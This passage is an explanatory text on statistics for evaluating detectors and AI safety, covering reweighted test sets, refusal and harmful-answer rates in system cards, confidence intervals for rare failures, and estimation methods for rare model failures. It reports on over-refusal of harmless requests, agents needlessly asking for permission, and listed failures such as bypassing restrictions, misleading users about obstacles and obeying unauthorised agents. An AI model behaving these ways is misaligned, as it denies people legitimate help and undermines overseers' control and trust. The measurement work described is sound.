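Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, tested reweighting where the right answer was known. They used AMLworld, a collection of artificial bank transactions, some of which belong to money-laundering schemes. Its two smallest test sets contain 1,015,669 and 1,384,810 transactions, of which 0.12% and 0.05% are illicit. A language model needs a separate prompt for each transaction, describing the surrounding accounts and transfers, so one pass over either set takes more than a million prompts.

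Nitarach and colleagues kept every illicit transaction, 1,251 in the set where they were more common and 756 in the other, and added two harmless ones for each. They chose the harmless ones with the help of three specialised detectors, one of which had trained on data that overlapped with the test set. They put the harmless transactions that these detectors scored as fairly suspicious in one stratum and included all of them in the test (363 and 269). They divided the rest into three strata by difficulty, from which a program drew at random. Each transaction's chance of being picked was known, so the program could give it an exact weight, one divided by that chance. The resulting sets have 3,753 and 2,268 transactions, and the full sets are 271 and 611 times as large.

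Retaining all the illicit transactions makes the count of false negatives exact, but the count of false positives is an estimate based on fairly few cases. In the first set, the 2,139 harmless transactions outside the suspicious stratum represent about a million, so their average weight is about 470. One false flag among them therefore adds about 470 false positives to the estimate, in a dataset with 1,251 illicit transactions.

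Nitarach and colleagues checked how closely the small sets reproduced the scores on the full ones. The match was exact for the detectors that had helped to choose the cases, but this proves little because the sets included every transaction those detectors had flagged. For a fairer check, they chose the cases with one family of detectors and tested a different family, repeating the random draw 500 times for each arrangement. The typical error in F1 was 0.00 to 2.58 percentage points, compared with 4.44 to 7.41 points when they drew the harmless transactions at random without strata and weighted them in the same way.

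An evaluator with only one draw would still have been very unsure of the result, because the 95% intervals were 27 to 55 points wide on average. They contained the true score at least 99.6% of the time, so they were wider than necessary, but the study has no narrower intervals known to be reliable. Both families also used the same input features. A detector that makes quite different mistakes, such as a language model, may flag many transactions outside the suspicious stratum, where the weights are large.

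The language models did this. Nitarach and colleagues tested seven models that have downloadable weights, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table compares some of the results on the first set with those of a detector that flags every transaction.

| System | Sensitivity | Precision on the enriched set | F1 on the enriched set | Estimated F1 on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
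| Flag everything | 100% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.246% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | 99.5% | 33.3% | 49.9% | 0.246% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with examples | 98.3% | 34.1% | 50.6% | 0.251% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with examples | 84.9% | 34.0% | 48.5% | 0.253% |

Sensitivity can be misleading by itself. GPT-OSS-20B had a sensitivity of 99.5%, missing about six of the 1,251 illicit transactions, but at its estimated precision it would have raised about a million false alarms to find the others. Across all seven models, precision on the full set was 0.94 to 1.03 times that of flagging every transaction.

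These figures are poor evidence about whether language models can detect money laundering. The prompts did not say which transaction the model should judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases the description left that transaction out. Nitarach and colleagues have released corrected prompts but had not yet run a model on them. The results do show how misleading sensitivity can be without a false positive rate. An F1 of 50% on an enriched set can also mislead, because a detector with no skill would get the same score.

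### Wrongful refusals and harmful answers in system cards

A chatbot can make the same two errors as a detector. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and helping with a harmful one is a false negative. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test to whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends measuring both errors and stating the statistical uncertainty. The company also warns against treating every refusal as a success. A model that refuses all questions about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, without helping people who needed it.

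Anthropic's system cards report both types of error. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives separate results for harmful and harmless single requests, then covers longer conversations. Child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and election integrity each have their own heading. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

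Reporting both rates together is useful because a change in a model often reduces one type of error while increasing the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A reader who saw only one of the two rates might think either model had simply improved or got worse.

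Some models improve on both error rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5, and gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 also refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6%. The gap between 99.71% and 84.3% is a reason to report chat and coding results separately, as Anthropic does.

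Error rates this small should be reported with counts. A wrongful refusal rate of 0.82% could mean 8 refusals among about 1,000 prompts or 820 among 100,000, and only the larger sample would allow a meaningful breakdown by topic. That breakdown can matter more than the overall rate. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that these refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. People who work on those subjects would have been wrongly refused far more often than 0.23% of the time.

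The cards also report uncertainty for some results. For example, Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error. The same card reports that in longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. An average can hide opposite changes like these.

Users may also get a different system from the one the evaluator tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. The standard harmlessness tests for the 5.1 versions used Mythos, so the low rate of wrongful refusals leaves out the harmless requests that Fable's filters block. The card acknowledges that the filters will block some of these requests, and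 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more blocking than with Opus 5's filters. A results table needs separate rows for the model, the filters, and the combination that people use.

Developers often publish counts of blocked requests, but these are not error rates. Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could come from fewer false positives, more misses, or both. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before, which would mean that false positives fell, but readers would need the miss rate for each category before and after the change to confirm this.

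A rate pooled over all users can hide failures in a small group, just as a pooled sensitivity can. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the less capable model. That could still be true if biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the filters interrupted all of them.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists five kinds of failure that nobody requested, which it uses to evaluate GPT-6.2: bypassing restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking improper actions, obeying unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the rules of the Model Spec. For several of these, the matching false positive is something other than a refusal to answer. For example, an agent that never exceeds its permissions might also stop to ask for permission it already has. The evaluator would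 have to count those interruptions to know how much usefulness was lost in getting the good score.

Such tradeoffs also arise when a developer adjusts a finished model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI as saying it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) got worse. A user would want to see the wrongful refusal rate before and after such a change, next to the jailbreak rate. Google's documentation for its Gemini models separates content safety from advanced capabilities, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. That division is useful but much coarser than a list of failure categories.

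Outside evaluators sometimes combine the two errors into one score to rank models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index based on five tests, with harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type. The score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Without the answer rate, a model that refused everything would rank first.

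But the ranking can depend on the weight chosen. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, and another scores 90% on both. If the refusal rate counts twice as much as the answer rate, the first model scores 89.3 and the second 90. If it counts three times as much, the first scores 91.8 and the second still scores 90. Artificial Analysis confines the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, where a heavy weight on refusal is easiest to defend. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

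The public record of results is less complete than the system cards alone suggest. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Most gave only a model, a benchmark and a score, with no way to trace the subset or scoring rule used. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The paper proposes labelling every score with its place in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to the subset and the metric. Anyone reporting a safety score would then have to name its risk category.

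### The gap between languages as a headline result

A category can also be a group of people. Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems judge messages by their words more than by what the messages do, and that this causes both false positives and false negatives. A system may flag harmless speech in a dialect because its words resemble abuse, and miss real threats in a language whose abusive words it never learned. They propose that evaluators publish the gap between the best-served and worst-served language communities as a main result, reporting false positives and false negatives together.

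Reporting only false positives can be misleading. A system that understands almost nothing in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so its false positive rate there is close to zero and its speakers appear to be treated fairly, even though they get almost no protection. Sabadin and colleagues found such a case when they tried their method on five openly available systems in eleven languages. Using a single threshold for every language can produce the same effect. If a system's scores run lower in one language than another, speakers of the first will get more misses and speakers of the second more false alarms.

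To distinguish a badly placed threshold from a failure to understand the messages, the study measured how well each system ranked harmful messages above harmless lookalikes, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored below the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew.

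This last result is a reason to publish the rates for each language as well as the gap. A developer could shrink the gap by making the system worse in its best languages, and the gap could also grow without anyone losing protection.

The measured gap is also biased upwards, for the same reason that the worst-category rate is too low. Suppose a system misses exactly 20% of harmful messages in each of eleven languages, and an evaluator tests it on 100 harmful messages per language. The measured miss rates would vary by about 4 points around 20% by chance, and the gap between the highest and the lowest would average about 13 points. Sabadin and colleagues point out this bias and show that the bootstrap, the usual way of putting an interval around the gap, is unreliable. The bootstrap recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the test cases, and one likely reason it fails is that resampling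 adds noise to rates that are already noisy. The evaluator therefore has to compare the measured gap with the gap that chance would produce in a test of that size if the true rates were equal.

### A model results table

The table below gives the invented results in enough detail to recalculate any of the summary figures. Each category's row pairs its failures with lookalikes from the same source. The numbers in the last column are guesses about real use, which an evaluator would have to support with a labelled random sample of traffic.

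| Stratum | Source of cases | Failures caught (true positives) | Failures missed (false negatives) | Sensitivity | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, not flagged (true negatives) | False positive rate | Assumed per 100,000 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Past traffic | 196 | 4 | 98% | 1 | 19 | 5% | 67 failures, 200 lookalikes |
| B | User complaints | 54 | 6 | 90% | 1 | 19 | 5% | 20 failures, 200 lookalikes |
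| C | Incident reports | 20 | 5 | 80% | 2 | 18 | 10% | 8 failures, 200 lookalikes |
| D | Written by experts | 6 | 4 | 60% | 3 | 17 | 15% | 3 failures, 200 lookalikes |
| E | Written by experts | 2 | 3 | 40% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 2 failures, 200 lookalikes |
| Ordinary harmless | Random sample of traffic | – | – | – | 3 | 897 | 0.33% | 98,900 cases |
| Estimate for 100,000 real cases | Reweighted from the rows above | 93 | 7 | 92.7% | 500 | 99,400 | 0.5% | 100 failures, 99,900 harmless |

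A published version would also need an uncertainty interval for each rate, the decision threshold, and the date and version of the system. The same layout works for a chatbot if harmful answers count as false negatives and wrongful refusals as false positives. It would also need a note on the grader's error rates.

The row for E deserves the most attention because, in 100,000 real cases, the detector would flag about 100 of E's lookalikes and catch less than one real E failure, or roughly 150 false alarms for every failure it finds. If lookalikes made up 5% of harmless traffic instead of 1%, the same counts would give an overall false positive rate of about 1.2% and a precision of about 7%.

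## How many cases does each category need?

The invented detector's 40% sensitivity in category E rests on five cases. A detector with a true sensitivity of 70% would score 40% or lower on five cases about 16% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with a result. The usual standard is a 95% interval, which means that if many evaluators each ran such a test and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

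### Confidence intervals for small counts

The textbook formula for an interval around a proportion is:

measured rate ± 1.96 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / number of cases)

The formula assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve centered on the true rate. This is accurate enough with hundreds of cases and a rate near 50%, but not with five cases or a rate near 100%. The exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 uses the probabilities of the counts instead.

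| Category | Caught | Textbook interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 of 200 | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.5% |
| B | 54 of 60 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| C | 20 of 25 | 64% to 96% | 59% to 93% |
| D | 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% |
| E | 2 of 5 | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% |

A sensitivity of −3% is impossible. The formula does worst when there are no errors, because the term under the square root is then zero and the interval has no width. A detector that truly catches 90% of D failures would catch all ten in the test set 35% of the time, and the formula would then put its sensitivity at exactly 100%.

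The exact method sets its limits at the true rates where the observed result would become surprising. At a sensitivity of 5.3%, a detector would catch two or more of five failures only 2.5% of the time, so 5.3% is the lower limit for E. At 85.3%, it would catch two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 85.3% is the upper limit. This interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is narrower (12% to 77% for E) and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, though not at every possible rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses it for directly sampled replies.

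These intervals suit a category chosen in advance. An evaluator who picks the worst of many categories after seeing the results also needs the safeguards described earlier for patterns found in errors.

### When the detector misses nothing

If the detector's true miss rate in a category is m, the chance that it catches all n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. When it does catch them all, the highest plausible miss rate is the m that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives only an upper limit; a two-sided 95% interval would use about 3.7/n.

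| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Many rare categories have about a dozen known examples. A detector that catches all 12 could still have a miss rate of up to 22%, and one that misses 10% of such failures would have a 28% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score therefore shows only that the detector probably doesn't miss most failures in the category. A dozen cases can, however, show that a detector is bad. If it misses 6 of the 12, the exact interval for its miss rate runs from 21% to 79%, and few people would want to rely on it.

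The rule also applies to false positives. Half of the invented detector's alarms would be real if its false positive rate were about 0.09%. To confirm a rate that low, an evaluator would have to run about 3,300 harmless cases without a false alarm. OpenAI's detection limit for a chatbot, about 3 failures in 100,000 replies, follows from the same rule.

### Variants of one case

An evaluator with 12 examples might have a language model rewrite each one 25 ways and test the detector on the resulting 300 prompts. If the detector missed none, the results would seem to rule out a miss rate of 1%. But a detector that recognises one wording of a request will probably recognise the others, so the 300 results are not independent. The formula that reduced three correlated graders to about 1.4 independent ones reduces 25 variants with a correlation of 0.5 to about 1.9 independent prompts. The 300 prompts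 then carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 12%. If the detector misses nothing, the results contain no information about the correlation, so it is safest to count only the 12 original cases. The variants are still useful for testing whether rewording a known example defeats the detector.

Testing AI agents raises the same problem when each task is run repeatedly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyzes 20 tasks run 20 times each, with a success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error, the typical size of the chance error, of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for the small number of tasks raises it to 7.3 points. The 400 runs therefore give about as much information as 47 independent ones, and running each task a thousand times would not remove the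 uncertainty from using only 20 tasks.

Whether that uncertainty matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running each question more times can be enough to estimate the first precisely. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot still gives one particular dangerous answer needs only these repeated runs. But a category such as "instructions for making a weapon" covers all the requests people might make for them, so estimating its failure rate takes more requests that differ from one another.

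### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

An evaluator with a limited budget for labels has to decide how to divide them among the categories. Suppose that 89% of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary, 10% are about medicine and 1% are about self-harm. The chatbot fails in 1% of the ordinary conversations, 10% of the medical ones and 20% of those about self-harm, or 2.1% overall. The evaluator doesn't know these rates yet and has the budget for 1,000 labels.

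Labels in proportion to size give self-harm only 10. An equal split gives every stratum about 333. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the split that estimates the overall rate most precisely, in which each stratum receives labels in proportion to:

size of the stratum × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

The square root measures how much the cases in a stratum vary. When almost every conversation in a stratum is harmless, one more label adds little information, so Neyman's split moves labels from ordinary conversations to medical ones.

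| Split of 1,000 labels | Ordinary | Medical | Self-harm | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the self-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 890 | 100 | 10 | 0.44 points | 12.6 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.51 points | 2.2 points |
| Neyman | 722 | 245 | 33 | 0.39 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 for self-harm, Neyman for the rest | 598 | 202 | 200 | 0.42 points | 2.8 points |

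Neyman's split is the best for the overall rate but poor for self-harm, where a standard error of 7 points on a rate of 20% leaves a range from roughly 6% to 34%. This happens because self-harm is 1% of traffic, so an error of 7 points there moves the overall rate by only 0.07 points. Reserving 200 labels for self-harm, as in the last row, cuts the error for that category by more than half and raises the overall error only from 0.39 to 0.42 points.

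Neyman's formula also needs the failure rates that the evaluator is trying to measure, so they are usually estimated from a small pilot sample. If a pilot had 20 self-harm conversations and no failures, the estimated rate would be zero and the formula would assign the category no labels. Setting a minimum number per category before the pilot prevents this, and the rule-of-three table is a reasonable guide to that minimum. If labels cost more in some strata because a specialist has to read them, the most efficient split also divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per label.

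### Borrowing from similar categories

Sometimes no more cases can be found, and for AI agents in particular, cost limits how many can be run. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute note that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. Their software is meant for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points, where the usual formulas are unreliable. It uses partial pooling, a compromise between estimating each category separately and combining them all. A hierarchical model assumes that the categories' true rates are scattered around a common average. It estimates the average and the scatter from all the data, then pulls each category's estimated rate towards the average, most strongly for the categories with the fewest cases.

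A simple version for the invented detector takes the typical sensitivity as 80% and gives that figure the weight of five extra cases, which suits the spread among the five categories fairly well:

estimated sensitivity = (failures caught + 5 × 80%) / (failures tested + 5)

The estimate for category A barely changes, from 98.0% to 97.6%. The estimate for category E rises from 40% to 60%, and its 95% interval narrows from 5–85% to 30–86%. This is a real improvement if the categories are alike, because five cases of E give an unstable estimate, and the detector's results on the 295 other failures are some evidence of how it will do on E.

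If E is unlike the other categories, however, the model hides the weakness the evaluator was looking for. Had the detector missed all five cases of E, the estimate would still be 40%. A category with no cases would get an estimate of 80%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a model of this kind to a leaderboard of AI agents, warns that such a model can produce estimates for comparisons with little data but cannot supply the missing evidence. Rare failures are often rare because they are odd, so the assumption that categories are similar is weakest for those with the fewest cases, whose estimates depend on it most.

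A hierarchical model helps less when data are plentiful. In an example from *HiBayES*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The hierarchical model gave a 95% interval of 44% to 49% for coding, and the textbook formula gives 44% to 50%. The overall scores differed more. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate was about 66%, midway between the two subjects.

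*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is closer to the situation with rare failures. It tested beginners on five tasks, comparing those who could use a language model with those who had only the internet. It fitted one statistical model that treated the tasks separately and another that partially pooled them, then chose the pooled model because it better predicted held-out data. This check is sensible, but it measures how well a model predicts on average, so it can favour pooling even when one small category is an exception.

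Evaluators can limit the damage in a few ways. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information only among related subdomains and treats the broader domains as independent, so data from one domain cannot fill a gap in another. A report can print the unpooled count next to the pooled estimate and state how much of each estimate is borrowed, a share that *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2025) treats as measurable. In the simple version above, that share is 2% for A and half for E. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines human labels with automatic scores. Its method gains precision when tasks share a scoring procedure, and its intervals stay valid even if the tasks differ.

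### Failures too rare for any affordable sample

If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 replies, a million replies will contain about ten failures. With only ten failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 in 100,000. Evaluators can't avoid this problem when testing a tumour detector, because measuring its sensitivity to a rare tumour requires patients who have that tumour. With a chatbot, they can intervene in the system that produces the failures, and several methods do so.

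*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a single reply per prompt can miss. The study put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always taking its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. However, an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one.

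**Importance sampling** replaces the chatbot with an altered version that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Each failure receives a weight:

weight = probability of this reply from the original model / probability of this reply from the altered model

Suppose the altered model fails once in 100 replies, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each failing reply. Then 1,000 replies from the altered model contain about ten failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 replies gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model. This is the same method used to reweight an enriched test set, except that the weights come from the model's own probabilities.

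Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a fixed direction to the internal activations that separates unsafe examples from safe ones, and blended the result with the original model to keep the weights from becoming extreme. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The altered model must produce every kind of failure that the original does, or the estimate leaves some out. A false positive from the judge can also greatly inflate the estimate. In the example above, one harmless reply with a weight of 1, if judged a failure, would add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is 100 times the true rate.

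**Extrapolation** measures the failure rate where failures are common and uses the trend to estimate the rate where they are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies it to models given further training to remove a fault. In one example, the extra training taught Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand replies from the model before or after this training typically contain no failures. The rule of three then puts both rates below 0.15%, so nobody can tell from these replies whether the training helped.

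ALE first compares the two models' probabilities for each next word and shifts them in the opposite direction from the training, past the original model, until failures are common. It then samples unlabelled replies at many strengths of this shift to find one where the failure rate is high but has not started to level off. Finally, it labels 1,024 replies at that strength. The share that fail gives the failure rate there, and the word probabilities in the failing replies show how fast the rate falls as the shift weakens. ALE then extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to both real models to estimate their failure rates.

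Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. Some direct counts included as few as five failures, which may explain part of the disagreement. The larger errors came in longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same replies did far worse in some of these tasks. In one, its estimate was about 1% of the directly counted rate because the pushed model failed in different ways from the real one. On short expressions that could fail in only one way, a version of importance sampling was more accurate but needed about four times as many labels.

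ALE assumes that the line stays straight between the point of measurement and the real model, and that the extra training affected the failure being measured. It also needs the full word probabilities of both models, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate along a similar path, between Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. Their method uses up to 30 times fewer rollouts to distinguish harmful prompts that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. A method could sort the prompts perfectly and still get every rate wrong by a factor of ten, so this figure is not comparable with ALE's.

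**Splitting** changes how computing effort is distributed without changing the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a version from molecular simulation. It starts many replies at once with equal weights, pauses at set points to sort the unfinished replies into similar groups, and gives each group the same number of continuations. To do this, it copies replies in small groups that seem headed for failure, dividing each reply's weight among its copies. It also removes replies from large, harmless groups and passes their weight to the remaining members. The total weight of the failing replies is the estimated failure rate. This estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, but bad groups make it very noisy.

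They tested it by estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories produces toxic ones. For one story opening, about a million ordinary samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Averaged over 40 runs, the three versions that grouped replies by the model's internal representations came within 1% to 4% of this rate. The close match is partly luck, because the ordinary samples included only about 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself. The best version was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many replies. A version that grouped replies only by a toxicity score, which requires no access to the model's internals, was less precise than ordinary sampling.

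Splitting did somewhat better on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where its averages were 14% to 26% away from the brute-force rates in three categories. Those brute-force rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to measure with modest computation. Splitting has a clearer advantage when an evaluator later widens the definition of a failure. On another story opening, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. Methods built around the original definition then gave rates about 60% too low, while splitting was off by 1% to 14%.

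### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

The methods above estimate how often one prompt leads to a failure. A deployed chatbot receives millions of different prompts, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the highest failure probability of any prompt in a large deployment. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p, however small, that the reply contains the failure, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend it to estimate the score that, say, one prompt in 90,000 would exceed.

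The experiments used 100,000 computer-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the models tested included Claude models from 2024. With 900 test prompts and a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability found. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, but a test that only recorded no failures in 900 replies would have given no forecast.

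In most of these experiments, the failure was one particular harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a telltale word, the forecasts were about as accurate but required far more sampling. The largest deployment they could check was only about a thousand times bigger than the test, far short of the billions of messages a popular chatbot receives. Above all, Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Ten prompts determine the line, so the forecast will be too low if the test set lacks the kind of request that works best, and people trying to misuse a chatbot change their requests until one works.

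## Do results on selected hard cases predict how often a system fails in use?

Results on selected cases are a poor guide to how often a system fails in use, because clear-cut cases make it look better than it is and cases chosen for their difficulty make it look worse. Medical researchers have measured the effect of clear-cut cases for decades. AI developers more often use hard cases, and in 2026 OpenAI compared predictions based on such cases with what happened after its models were released.

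### Clear-cut patients and healthy controls

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look too accurate if the people in the study do not cover a broad enough range of sickness and health. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that looked promising as a test for cancer in early studies but not in later ones.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that most diseases come in degrees, and that a test makes most of its errors on people near the line between sick and healthy. A study that compares hospital patients with healthy volunteers leaves out most of those people. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because a test really does perform differently in different groups.

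A hypothetical test for bacterial infection illustrates the problem. In a study of 40 infected hospital patients and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% of people are infected, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. A family doctor who used the hospital figures and the correct prevalence of 10% would calculate that a patient with a positive result has a 78% chance of infection, when the true chance is 50%. Reweighting a test set to the real prevalence therefore corrects for how common the failures are, but not for how obvious they are. To correct for that as well, an evaluator would need separate strata for clear and doubtful cases.

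In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) examined 218 evaluations of medical tests. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds of a positive result in a healthy one. Studies that recruited sick people and controls separately reported odds ratios three times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). If a test's true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, tripling its odds ratio would make both appear to be about 90%.

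*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn reported odds ratios about 50% higher than those that did. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls reported odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but only five studies had this design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37. That estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the factor of three.

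Studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg show how much the choice of patients can affect results. In a study that enrolled patients in turn, emergency clinicians found 70% of the clots. Other studies that didn't enrol patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100%, perhaps because they left out complicated patients and unclear scans.

The effect varies by test. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports that such design flaws generally affect sensitivity more than specificity. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a test for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. The results barely changed when it left out four studies whose controls had not been suspected of having tuberculosis. The other five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. People without the infection have no such DNA in their samples,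 so a healthy control is probably no easier to classify than someone with another disease of the spine. This reasoning does not apply to a program that reads images or messages, because many harmless cases look like failures.

### Heart tracings from old records and from new patients

The same problem appears in recent work on AI. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies, with 94,510 participants, of programs that look for heart attacks in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Seven studies were retrospective, meaning the researchers ran the program on existing records. The other three were prospective, meaning the researchers enrolled patients first and collected the results as they came in.

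| Study design | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 92.3% (83.5% to 96.6%) | 96.9% | 80.2% |
| Prospective | 66.2% (63.3% to 69.0%) | 93.0% | 47.7% |

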